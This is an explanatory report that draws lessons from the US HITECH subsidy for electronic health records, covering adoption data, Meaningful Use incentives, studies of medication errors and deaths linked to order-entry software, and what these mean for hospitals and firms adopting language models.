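# Lessons from Subsidized Electronic Health Record Adoption for Deploying Language Models Safely

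## Electronic health records, the 2009 subsidy and language models at work

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software clinicians use to keep and read patients' records and to order care. In 2008, only about one in eleven American hospitals had even a basic one. The following year Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and clinicians to adopt EHRs and later penalized those that did not, and by 2018 nearly every hospital had one. Researchers who studied the rollout found benefits, but also safety problems caused by the software or by how hospitals had set it up. Hospitals, firms and government agencies are now using language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of writing that produce text in response to requests. The EHR rollout is an obvious place to look for guidance on doing this safely, but its lessons depend on an accurate account of what happened.

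### One drug order, from screen to bedside

PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, divides the handling of a medication order into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. With paper orders, a hospital doctor prescribing gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, wrote the order by hand. Someone in the pharmacy read it, a pharmacist checked it and released the drug, and a nurse gave it to the patient. Bad handwriting or an ambiguous abbreviation could cause an error that reached the patient.

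With an EHR, the doctor opens the patient's chart and picks the drug in computerized order entry (CPOE), the part of the EHR in which clinicians order drugs, tests and treatments. The order form comes filled in with a usual dose, route and frequency, which the doctor can accept or change. The software compares the order with the patient's recorded allergies, other drugs and laboratory results. If the patient's creatinine (a blood measure that rises when the kidneys work poorly) is high, a warning appears, and the doctor may choose another drug, lower the dose or dismiss the warning. The prefilled dose and the warning are both clinical decision support, the alerts and advice that an EHR gives during care.

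The electronic order goes straight to the pharmacy, so nobody has to decipher handwriting. A pharmacist checks again for interactions and allergies, then releases the drug. On the ward, a nurse confirms the patient, drug, dose and time. In many hospitals, the nurse does this by scanning barcodes on the wristband and the package. The nurse then records the dose in the EHR.

Much of this depends on choices that the software's developers didn't make. Someone at the hospital decided which warnings would interrupt a doctor, and someone connected the laboratory's computer to the record. In this report, the vendor is the company that develops or sells the software, and the deployer is the hospital, firm or agency that configures it and puts it to use. The installed system is the product as one deployer has configured, connected and updated it, and it can differ a lot between two customers of the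 same vendor. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Doctor Will See Your Electronic Health Record Now*, a history of the rollout, hospitals that share a vendor can still struggle to exchange patient data because each has customized its system.

### Why the government paid

The American government wanted EHRs to reduce medical errors and costs. Two Institute of Medicine reports, *To Err Is Human* and *Crossing the Quality Chasm*, had described a system with duplicated tests, misused drugs and poor communication between providers. Health spending had risen from $74.1 billion in 1970 to more than $1.4 trillion in 2000. In 2004 President George W. Bush set a goal of moving the country to EHRs by 2014. A year later the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that hospitals and doctors' offices would save at least $77 billion a year once they had adopted EHRs.

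The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, thought RAND had overstated the savings, partly because RAND assumed that providers would widely adopt the systems and use them well. IEEE Spectrum has since found no rigorous national study that shows savings on the scale RAND estimated.

A 2004 executive order had also created the federal health IT office, known as ONC (called ASTP in some documents from 2024 to 2026). Its job was to plan the move to electronic records, develop standards for exchanging data and set criteria for certifying products. Its work also covers safety, since the statute that now governs it, as published by the Government Publishing Office, calls for an infrastructure that "improves health care quality" and "reduces medical errors".

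Before the subsidy, physicians were slow to adopt EHRs. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act* (2009), cited an estimate that only about 5% of physicians had a fully functional EHR. It blamed high costs, limited financial incentives and a lack of interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange and use data.

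The HITECH Act was part of the economic stimulus bill that President Barack Obama signed on February 17, 2009. It wrote ONC into law and, from 2011, offered Medicare payments to hospitals and doctors who used certified EHRs, with later penalties for those who did not. To receive the payments, hospitals and doctors had to meet measures of EHR use known as Meaningful Use. CBO expected the payments and penalties to raise Medicare and Medicaid spending by $32.7 billion between 2009 and 2019, and expected the law to save the two programs $12.5 billion over the same years.

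Officials also decided to get systems running first, during the five years of incentives, and leave interoperability for later. According to IEEE Spectrum, they reasoned that setting standards too early might lock the industry into outdated methods, and that no hospital had a business reason to make its patients' records easy to take elsewhere.

### How far adoption went

ONC publishes the adoption figures in *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026) and *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). The hospital figures cover acute care hospitals that the federal government does not run.

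| Year | Hospitals with a basic EHR | Hospitals with a certified EHR | Office-based physicians with an EHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | – | 17% |
| 2010 | 16% | – | 28% |
| 2012 | 44% | 91% | 40% |
| 2014 | 76% | 99% | 51% |
| 2016 | 88% | 99% | 77% |
| 2018 | 98% | 99% | 82% |
| 2020 | – | 99% | 82% |
| 2022 | – | 99% | 84% |
| 2024 | – | 99% | 91% |

The share of hospitals with a basic EHR, one that could document care, take orders and show results, rose from 9% to 98% in ten years, so the claim of near-universal adoption holds. The usual summary, a rise from 9% to over 99%, mixes two measures because it starts with basic EHRs and ends with those certified through ONC's program. The two measures differed widely in 2012, when 44% of hospitals had a basic EHR and 91% had a certified one. Hospitals also did not start from paper alone. In 2008, 69% kept partly electronic records and another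 7% kept fully electronic ones. The physicians' column is less reliable. It ends with a figure for certified products, which did not exist until late 2010, so the measure must change somewhere in the column.

CBO forecast that, with the law in place, about 70% of hospitals and 90% of physicians would adopt electronic health records by 2019. Hospitals passed 70% by 2014, but physicians reached 90% only around 2024. CBO also expected 45% of hospitals and 65% of physicians to adopt without the law, so crediting the subsidy with the whole increase would be wrong. *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024* is ONC's final formal report on the subject.

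Epic Systems held 43.7% of the acute care market and 56.9% of hospital beds in 2025, according to KLAS Research figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. A design decision at this one company can therefore reach more than half of the country's hospital beds, though each hospital may make local changes.

### Language models at work

The simplest way for an organization to use a language model is as a chat assistant that answers employees' questions and drafts text on request. On its own, the model can draw only on its training and whatever the user types or pastes in. Many organizations therefore add retrieval, in which software searches the organization's documents and gives the model relevant passages along with the question.

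Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant of this sort that they built into the Epic record at a Brussels university hospital. When a doctor types a question, the software assembles a prompt containing the date, the doctor's name and role, the patient's age and sex, and the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunizations, each with the date it was recorded. It then adds up to 20 signed notes and reports from the hospital's files, to a limit of 50,000 characters, and the ten most recent documents of selected types from other providers in the region. The system can also search the hospital's procedures and a selection of medical literature. The model, which runs on the hospital's own server, then writes an answer. A finding in a note outside those 20 does not enter the prompt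 by this route, so here too the deployer's settings shape what the clinician sees.

After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the assistant to all its clinicians. In five months, 1,028 users started 14,910 conversations, mostly to find information or get help with documents. Griot and colleagues studied whether clinicians would use the tool and deliberately did not measure time saved or effects on patients. A law firm can build a similar tool for its contracts, or a city agency for its procedures.

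An ambient scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. Speech recognition transcribes the conversation, a language model condenses the transcript into a note, and the clinician is supposed to read and correct the draft before signing it. Demand for these tools comes largely from the EHR itself. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, cite an estimate that clinicians spend nearly two hours on documentation for every hour with patients, and American providers already employed more than 100,000 human scribes. Messages from patients add to the workload. They rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant (2026), and EHRs now draft replies for clinicians to review.

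An agent is a language model that can act through software tools as well as produce text. The Brussels assistant does this in a limited way when it runs a literature search, reads the results and tries a better query. In the gentamicin example, an assistant might summarize the patient's kidney results and a scribe might write the drug into the note, while an agent could place the order. Placing an order is riskier than drafting a note because a clinician can correct a draft before signing it, whereas an action may take effect before anyone reviews it.

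National figures for hospitals come from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or audio, and in this survey it mostly means language models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) put the share for 2025 at 77%, which exceeded the share using predictive AI (69%) for the first time. Predictive models estimate the chance of an outcome, such as sepsis or a fall, and hospitals have had them in some form for decades.

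Richwine and colleagues say the use of generative AI more than doubled, but their 2024 figure counts only tools inside the EHR, while the 77% for 2025 also includes tools outside it. The 2025 figure for tools inside the EHR is 61%, so the use of generative AI roughly doubled in a year, which is still very fast.

Scribes were the most common use in the 2025 survey, reported by 73% of hospitals. Yang and Graetz used Epic's customer data for June 2025 and found scribes at 62.6% of hospitals on Epic. That is lower than one would expect, given that Epic's customers adopt AI more readily than other hospitals. Yang and Graetz counted only scribes listed in Epic's marketplace, which may explain some of the gap. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports a 2026 survey in which 68% of health systems used AI for note-taking. It seems safe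 to put the share using scribes between three-fifths and three-quarters. In 2025, 45% of hospitals used AI to suggest billing codes, 42% to draft messages to patients, 34% to write discharge summaries and 32% to run a chatbot for patients.

These percentages include every hospital that reported any use. A hospital could answer yes if one clinic used one AI scribe, while a basic EHR had to handle notes, orders and results. This difference weakens Richwine and colleagues' claim that generative AI has spread faster than EHRs did between 2011 and 2014, when federal incentives were large. Generative AI has, however, spread without an equivalent of the HITECH Act.

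The suppliers are different too. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers, 61% had tools from their EHR vendor and 29% had tools they developed themselves, which Richwine and colleagues think usually means adapting a commercial model. A hospital may therefore depend on several vendors for a single note, and may be partly a developer itself. Richwine and colleagues expect the pace of adoption to cause problems familiar from the EHR years, as staff work out good practice, fit the tools into daily routines and decide who is responsible for them.

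Whether the EHR years offer usable advice to deployers of language models depends on which failures of health records recur with language models, and which of the remedies that vendors, hospitals and regulators tried worked well enough to copy.

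## Paying for adoption: what incentives reward and what they miss

Adoption is incentive-driven when someone other than the user changes the price of using a tool or of doing without it, so the decision depends on more than what the tool is worth to the user. In ordinary demand, the buyer pays the full price because the tool seems worth it. Incentives also differ from a legal mandate, under which refusing to use the tool is illegal.

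Under the HITECH Act, a doctor who kept paper charts in 2015 lost 1% of her Medicare payments but broke no law. People still often call the act a mandate, including CEPR, a Washington think tank that is critical of it. Writers on AI use the word just as loosely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for anything from an employer's stated expectation to enforced adoption.

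### What HITECH paid for

Most of the money came through Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. According to a fact sheet from CMS (2010), the agency that runs Medicare, a doctor who worked mainly outside hospitals could receive a bonus worth 75% of her Medicare charges for the year, up to a cap that depended on when she joined the incentive program.

| First year of use | Yearly caps | Most a doctor could receive |
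|---|---|---|
| 2011 or 2012 | $18,000, $12,000, $8,000, $4,000, $2,000 | $44,000 |
| 2013 | $15,000, $12,000, $8,000, $4,000 | $39,000 |
| 2014 | $12,000, $8,000, $4,000 | $24,000 |
| 2015 or later | none | $0 |

A doctor needed only $24,000 of Medicare charges to reach even the highest cap.

To calculate a hospital's payment, CMS began with $2 million and added $200 for each discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th. It then multiplied the sum by Medicare's share of the hospital's inpatient days, adjusted for charity care. The hospital received the full amount in its first year, then three-quarters, half and a quarter of it over the next three years. A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year and a Medicare share of 45% would have received about $1.7 million in the first year and $4.2 million over four years. If it had waited until 2015 to start, it would have received about $1.3 million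 in total.

Medicaid, the state-run program for people with low incomes, paid doctors more and required less of them at the start. According to *Medicare and Medicaid EHR Incentive Program Basics*, a 2012 CMS page, a doctor could collect $63,750 over six years. To receive the first $21,250, a third of the total, she only had to adopt, install or upgrade a certified product, and didn't have to show that she used it.

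To earn Medicare's incentive payments, a doctor had to meet the Meaningful Use measures as well as have the software. CMS warned on its *EHR Incentive Programs* page that this was "NOT a reimbursement program" for purchases. *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* (2010) set the first measures. Among patients taking any medication, more than 30% had to have at least one drug order entered through computerized provider order entry (CPOE). More than 40% of eligible prescriptions had to be sent to the pharmacy electronically. More than 80% of patients needed an entry in their problem list, even if it only recorded that they had no known problems. The doctor also had to switch on checks for drug interactions and allergies and set up one additional clinical decision support rule.

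In the first year, a doctor had to meet the Meaningful Use measures for any 90 days in a row, and after that for whole years. She attested to her own results in an online system run by CMS or her state. From 2015, Medicare cut payments to doctors who had not shown Meaningful Use, by 1% at first and eventually by as much as 5%. It also reduced the yearly payment increase for hospitals that had not shown it.

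Medicare had paid $16.7 billion by October 2014, according to the National Law Review, and $16.5 billion of that was for Stage 1, the first and easiest set of measures. This is partly because Stage 2 had opened only about a year earlier. But the schedule also put the largest payments in the first years, when the requirements were lightest.

### One clinic's decision in 2013

A hypothetical clinic has three doctors who still keep paper records in June 2013. Each bills Medicare $120,000 a year, and the clinic has too few Medicaid patients to qualify for the Medicaid incentive program. The doctors are choosing between two certified record systems that cost the same. The first vendor can install its system in August, but the doctors found that system slow in the demonstration. They prefer the second system, which its vendor cannot install until February 2014.

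For 2013 to count as its first year, the clinic must begin its 90 days by October 3. With the slower system, it could meet that deadline, and the three doctors could collect $117,000 between them. If they wait for the system they prefer, they can collect at most $72,000. If they stay on paper, they get nothing, and Medicare cuts their payments by $3,600 in 2015 and by up to $18,000 annually in later years.

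Waiting for the better system therefore costs $45,000. Suppose the slower system wastes ten minutes of each doctor's working day. That is about 110 hours a year across the clinic, or 440 hours over four years, so waiting is worthwhile if an hour of a doctor's time is worth more than about $102, which it probably is. But the doctors know the $45,000 exactly, whereas the ten minutes is a guess from a demonstration, so a clinic in this position might understandably sign with the first vendor. The clinic would then meet every Meaningful Use measure, none of which counted the lost time.

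### How much adoption the money bought

The best-known estimate comes from a 2017 study by health policy researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha. They compared 4,268 hospitals that could receive the payments with 851 that could not (University of Michigan, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*, 2017). The ineligible hospitals were those outside Medicare's standard payment system for inpatient care, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The data covered 2008 to 2015 and came from the annual survey of the American Hospital Association, a trade group (AHA, 2017).

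Among eligible hospitals, the share with an EHR grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the incentives and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, it grew by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 after. Adler-Milstein and Jha used the ineligible hospitals to estimate what would have happened without the payments. Annual growth rose by 11.0 points among eligible hospitals and by 3.2 among ineligible ones, so they attribute the difference, about 8 points a year, to the program. Over five years that comes to roughly 40 points. The Congressional Budget Office had forecast an effect of 25 points for hospitals, but its forecast ran to 2019, which gave hospitals more time to adopt without payments.

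It seems safe to conclude that the payments sped up adoption, but the size of the effect is less certain. The method assumes that without the payments both groups would have sped up by the same amount, but their adoption trends already differed before the law. Eligible hospitals may have been readier to respond to cheaper software or to pressure from other hospitals, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate would be too low if the program led some ineligible hospitals to adopt, for example because a sister hospital had just bought a system.

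Adler-Milstein and Jha measured only adoption, not what came after it. When the study came out, Jha wrote in a post reproduced by Fierce Healthcare that the hard part now was using the records to improve care. By then hospitals had received about $21 billion. Adler-Milstein told the University of Michigan that this might not feel like money well spent yet, but it would in a decade.

### Use without benefit

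It is hard to pay a doctor for preventing errors or lowering costs, because those benefits take years to appear and depend on much besides her software. But the software can calculate at any time what share of her orders go through computerized order entry. So the program paid for use and assumed that the benefits would follow.

Paying for adoption does not guarantee its benefits. The Meaningful Use rules required doctors to turn on drug interaction checks but did not measure whether the warnings were useful or whether doctors read them. A clinic with limited time also has a reason to prioritize the tasks that count towards payment. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it. Attestation and certification were also vulnerable because they relied on honest reporting, and at least one vendor later settled federal allegations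 that it had cheated on its certification.

The payments also changed what vendors had reason to build. According to IEEE Spectrum, established vendors were earning about $2 billion a year when the program began, and the subsidy drew in many new ones that would promise almost anything to make a sale. A 2013 RAND report quoted by IEEE Spectrum found that few other service industries had faced such large incentives to adopt a specific, heavily regulated technology that had "not yet matured". CEPR argues that the rush favored established vendors and that the law came with no rules for testing or monitoring the software. The claim about testing is too strong, since products had to pass certification tests, but those tests evaluated the product rather than the system as installed in a clinic.

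The program's defenders reply, as officials did at the time, that adoption had to come first. There is also a good economic argument for subsidies, because hospitals paid for EHRs while much of the expected saving would go to insurers and to other providers who received their records. Hospitals therefore had reason to buy less than was good for the system as a whole. Adler-Milstein makes the point more generally when she recommends government incentives "where market failures exist".

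This is a good argument for paying for adoption, but it doesn't justify the schedule. Congress could have offered the same total and let clinics start two years later and still receive most of it. Adoption would have been slower, and the clinic in the example would have bought the better system. A Stanford Medicine survey cited by IEEE Spectrum provides some evidence for both sides. More than 60% of respondents thought EHRs had improved care, and 59% of the physicians thought their system needed a complete overhaul.

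### What pushes language models into use

The adoption-first argument is much weaker for language models. An ambient scribe, if it works, saves time for the clinic that pays for it, so there is less need for a subsidy. Most hospitals had already adopted generative AI by 2025 without a subsidy. Some of this adoption came from ordinary demand, but incentives also contributed, and most of them came from employers and vendors.

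Some employers now require employees to use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. An employee whose manager tracks usage is in much the same position as a doctor under Meaningful Use, except that her job is at stake instead of a bonus. Employers also make the tools free for employees. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers had no spending limit, and the monthly bill for one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

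Vendors have subsidized adoption too. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year of access to their assistants for $1. At that price, a buyer doesn't have to ask whether the product is worth its cost until after staff have come to rely on it. The effect of competition is harder to measure. He et al. say that employers base their mandates on the large payoffs that industry leaders publicly promise. A company that believes its rivals are already getting those payoffs will find it hard to wait for better evidence.

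Government money has played a smaller part so far. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes ONC, asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care through regulation, reimbursement and research funding. In the request (Federal Register, 2025), HHS conceded that its payment policies often have unintended consequences and that paying a fee for each service can lead to "massive spending bubbles".

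HHS received nearly 500 responses to its request for information on AI by the February deadline, according to Sheppard Mullin's *HHS Asks the Public*. Many organizations wanted more clarity about payment. Rosenstein's *AAMC Responds to HHS RFI on Accelerating Use of AI* reports that the medical colleges' association said uncertain reimbursement and an unclear return on investment were holding adoption back. AdvaMed (2026), which represents medical device makers, complained that CMS had been asking for comments on digital medicine for eight years and had done little with them.

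HHS officials discussed regulation and research, but not reimbursement, in a public update on June 25, 2026, transcribed in HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). Discoveries in Health Policy's *The June 25 HHS Update on AI in Clinical Care* (2026) also noted the omission. The officials said respondents had asked for better coordination between agencies, help with implementation and governance, and better ways to judge the quality of clinical AI tools.

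The officials' presentations included nothing like HITECH's offer to pay every hospital and doctor who could show they used electronic health records. The closest was a prize competition for organizations that coordinate care at home for people with complex needs, in which, an official said, "we want to reward the use of AI". A related competition funds AI tools for caregivers.

A larger research program at ARPA-H, the department's agency for ambitious health research, is paying for an agent that could diagnose patients with heart failure and change their medication. The program also funds separate teams to build a system to supervise the agent, and is recruiting health systems to test the agent in randomized trials. This is close to the reverse of HITECH, which paid for wide use before the benefits had been shown.

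CMS has also tied payment to results in its ACCESS model, which it scheduled to begin in July 2026. Under the model, Medicare pays organizations to manage chronic conditions with the help of technology, and full payment depends on measured outcomes such as lower blood pressure. An organization can use AI for this, but it earns nothing extra for doing so unless its patients do better.

### Two studies of programmers

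Programming is a good field for studying what happens when an employer rewards measured output from AI, because nearly every step leaves a record. Programmers save their work in small batches called commits. They then propose a change to the shared program in a pull request, which colleagues review before merging. Someone later packages a set of changes as a release that users can install.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

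The order seems to have had little direct effect, since output barely changed in the month it was announced. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at once in early 2026, and they could not tell how much of it was also due to AI.

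The developers don't seem to have split the same work into more pull requests, which would be the obvious example of Goodhart's law here. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change also stayed flat, although the number of reversals per developer rose 1.4 times. The flat share is reassuring but fairly weak evidence about quality, because programmers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem serious enough to undo it. He and colleagues had no data on incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain, and they say they cannot rule out problems of that kind.

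The clearer drawback was that humans reviewed a smaller share of the work. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The company's target could not measure these changes because it counted every pull request equally, whether or not anyone had read it closely.

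Human review has also declined in software development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human comments per thousand lines of code from early 2024 to June 2026. They fell to 36% of their starting level on pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% on pull requests without them. The second decline suggests that reviewers are generally short of time, although undetected AI use could explain some of it.

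*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI tools affected both the code developers wrote and the software they released. It used records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

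The popular comparison of 180% with 30% is a little unfair. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot publish a release. The like-for-like comparison is 140% with 30%, which is still a large gap.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means more code is a poor replacement for more human effort. If the two inputs count equally at some stage and human effort stays fixed, doubling the code raises that stage's output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

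The gains shrink again when software reaches users. More new apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, where the results could differ.

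The two studies are reasonably consistent. A company that rewards merged pull requests is measuring a middle step in the chain from commits to releases, where output can double. Its AI program would probably have looked even more successful if it had counted commits, and much less successful if it had counted releases. Meaningful Use measured an early step in a similar chain, since entering an order through CPOE comes several steps before a patient avoids a harmful drug.

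Measures closer to the benefit are better, but they're often slow or noisy, and organizations will keep using the convenient ones. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much humans review, and how closely, alongside any target for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can proceed without human review. A hospital encouraging its doctors to use ambient scribes could do something similar. If it counts only the visits at which a doctor used the scribe, a doctor who signs every draft unread will score very well. Checking a sample of signed notes against recordings of the visits, with patients' consent, would cost more but would detect this problem.

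## Patient harm linked to health records: how much is established

Years before Meaningful Use rewarded doctors for entering drug orders electronically, researchers found that computerized order entry (CPOE) could itself cause errors. Those findings are still well supported. The claim that EHRs have harmed patients on balance has much weaker support, and most of the evidence is against it.

### Malfunctions, use errors and changes in workflow

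A safety event is an incident that harmed someone or could have. A safety event that caused no harm, whether because somebody caught it or by luck, is a near miss. An event is software-related if it probably would not have happened had the vendor designed the software differently or the hospital configured or introduced it differently.

In a malfunction, the software does something it should not. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey of Swiss physicians. A doctor stopped a patient's steroid and ordered a new dose to start the next day, but the system changed the start date to "immediately", which led to a double dose.

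A use error is a mistake that a system's design makes likely even when the software runs as specified. For example, a Swiss doctor's medication screen began each day at 7 a.m., so the doctor didn't see that someone had already prescribed a drug at 6:50. The doctor prescribed it again, which caused an overdose.

Software can also remove a safeguard by changing the workflow. When a children's hospital in Pittsburgh introduced CPOE, staff could no longer send orders while a child was traveling from another hospital. They had to wait until the child had arrived and someone had registered the admission. This delay occurred even though the software and its users were both doing what the hospital intended.

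Many events have more than one cause. *Clinical Informatics Team Members' Perspectives on Health Information Technology Safety* recounts the case of a 16-year-old who received 39 antibiotic pills instead of one. The order screen was confusing and forced the doctor to prescribe by weight, and a pharmacy robot had taken over a check that a person might have done better. Separating the causes is still useful because a vendor can patch a malfunction, but the hospital usually has to fix a harmful workflow.

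### Documented incidents and net effect

Incidents of this kind are common. In the Swiss survey, 398 of 1,933 physicians (21%) said that an incident with their system had put patient safety at risk in the previous four weeks. Half of those 398 had not formally reported it, and 17.6% had told nobody. Physicians new to a system seemed more likely to have an incident, since 43% of those who had one had used their system for less than a year, compared with 27% of the whole sample.

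These figures are probably somewhat high, because fewer than one in ten invited physicians completed the survey, and those with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. Schwappach and colleagues also asked physicians for their own view of the risk and did not check whether any patients were harmed.

*Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors* cites 889 medication error reports from Pennsylvania in the first half of 2016 that listed health IT as a contributing factor. Healthcare Dive reported on a federal survey in which 59% of hospitals had an unplanned EHR outage in 2014, and about a quarter of those hospitals delayed care as a result.

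Counting incidents cannot show whether patients are safer with an EHR than with paper. Suppose a hospital with paper orders has 100 preventable drug injuries a year. It installs CPOE, which prevents 60 of them and causes 10 new ones. Investigators could correctly attribute all 10 to the software, even though total injuries fell from 100 to 50. The hospital can use the documented incidents to identify what to fix, but measuring the net effect requires comparing injuries or deaths with and without the software.

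### Twenty-two risks at one hospital

The best-known study of errors from order entry is *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), by Koppel, Metlay and colleagues. They studied a 750-bed teaching hospital in Philadelphia between 2002 and 2004. They interviewed doctors, nurses, pharmacists and managers, held five focus groups and followed staff at work. They also surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of those who regularly ordered drugs through the system. They found 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

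Some problems arose because the hospital's computer systems split up information or failed to share it. The order screen, for example, listed drugs in the units that the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy bought 10 mg units, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors mistook that for the usual dose. In the previous three months, 73% of the junior doctors had used the screen to find a low dose of a drug they rarely prescribed. Approval for antibiotics lapsed after three days, but the reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, and doctors now ordered mainly from the electronic one. Among the junior doctors, 83% had seen a gap in a patient's antibiotic treatment.

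Other problems came from software that did not fit the way people worked. Patients' names did not appear on every screen, and seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens. An intern who entered an evening order after midnight and scheduled it for "tomorrow" at 7 a.m. delayed it by a day.

Koppel and colleagues slightly overstate how often the risks occurred. Their abstract says that three-quarters of the junior doctors had observed each of these risks, and concludes that the risks occurred at least weekly. But the survey covered only 10 of the 22 risks, and the share of doctors who had encountered each tabulated problem at least once in three months ranged from 51% to 92%. Only 22% had canceled a drug hours late at least a few times a week.

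The study quickly drew criticism, as *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005) reported. The software dated from the late 1960s, its vendor had stopped selling it in the late 1990s, and the hospital had replaced it in 2004. David Bates, a physician whose own research had found that CPOE cut medication errors by up to 80%, objected that Koppel and colleagues had not measured whether errors rose or fell overall. The head of AHRQ, the federal agency that supported the work, also warned in a statement that results from one hospital and one product might not represent the industry (AHRQ, 2005).

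Koppel agreed that the system was old and that many newer ones did not have its problems to the same degree, but said the newer systems had introduced new kinds of error. He also told California Healthline, in *CPOE Study Draws Strong Reaction From Medical, IT Community*, that the hospital's software had received an update only months before he studied it.

Bates was right that the study gives no evidence that CPOE causes more errors than it prevents, though it is good evidence that CPOE can cause them. The complaint about the system's age has held up less well. Twenty years later, Swiss physicians described orders for the wrong patient, duplicate prescriptions that the software missed, crashes, and drug information that doctors could see only by clicking further. The frequencies from Philadelphia are out of date, but many of the same kinds of error still occur.

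### Deaths at children's hospitals

A Pittsburgh study published nine months after Koppel's is more alarming because it counted deaths. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, expected to show that CPOE saved lives. Their hospital had installed it throughout the building in six days. They studied 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals for specialized care during the 13 months before the installation and the 5 months after.

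Before computerized physician order entry (CPOE) was installed, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%), and afterwards 36 of 548 did (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died, so there were about 21 more deaths than expected. After adjusting for other risk factors, Han and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the installation (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

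A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the hospital had made other changes at the same time. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) list them in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, a letter about the study. Besides the rule against early orders, the hospital had moved drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, doctors were farther from nurses when writing orders, and staff across the hospital had new roles. Han's team themselves suggested that drugs took longer to reach patients, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). Five months is also too short to average out seasonal illness.

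These changes make it less likely that the software alone caused the harm. But the hospital made them as part of introducing the software, or alongside it, so the study is still a serious warning about how an installation can go wrong.

Before installing the same product, leaders at Seattle Children's Hospital worked with their counterparts in Pittsburgh to find out what had happened there. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) reports that Seattle used standard sets of orders to make entry faster, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Mortality in its intensive care unit was 4.2% before installation and 3.46% in the 13 months after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third study of pediatric intensive care, by Keene and colleagues, also found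 no significant change. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* gives that study's confidence interval for the odds ratio of death as 0.32 to 1.57, which is consistent with anything from a large fall to a considerable rise.

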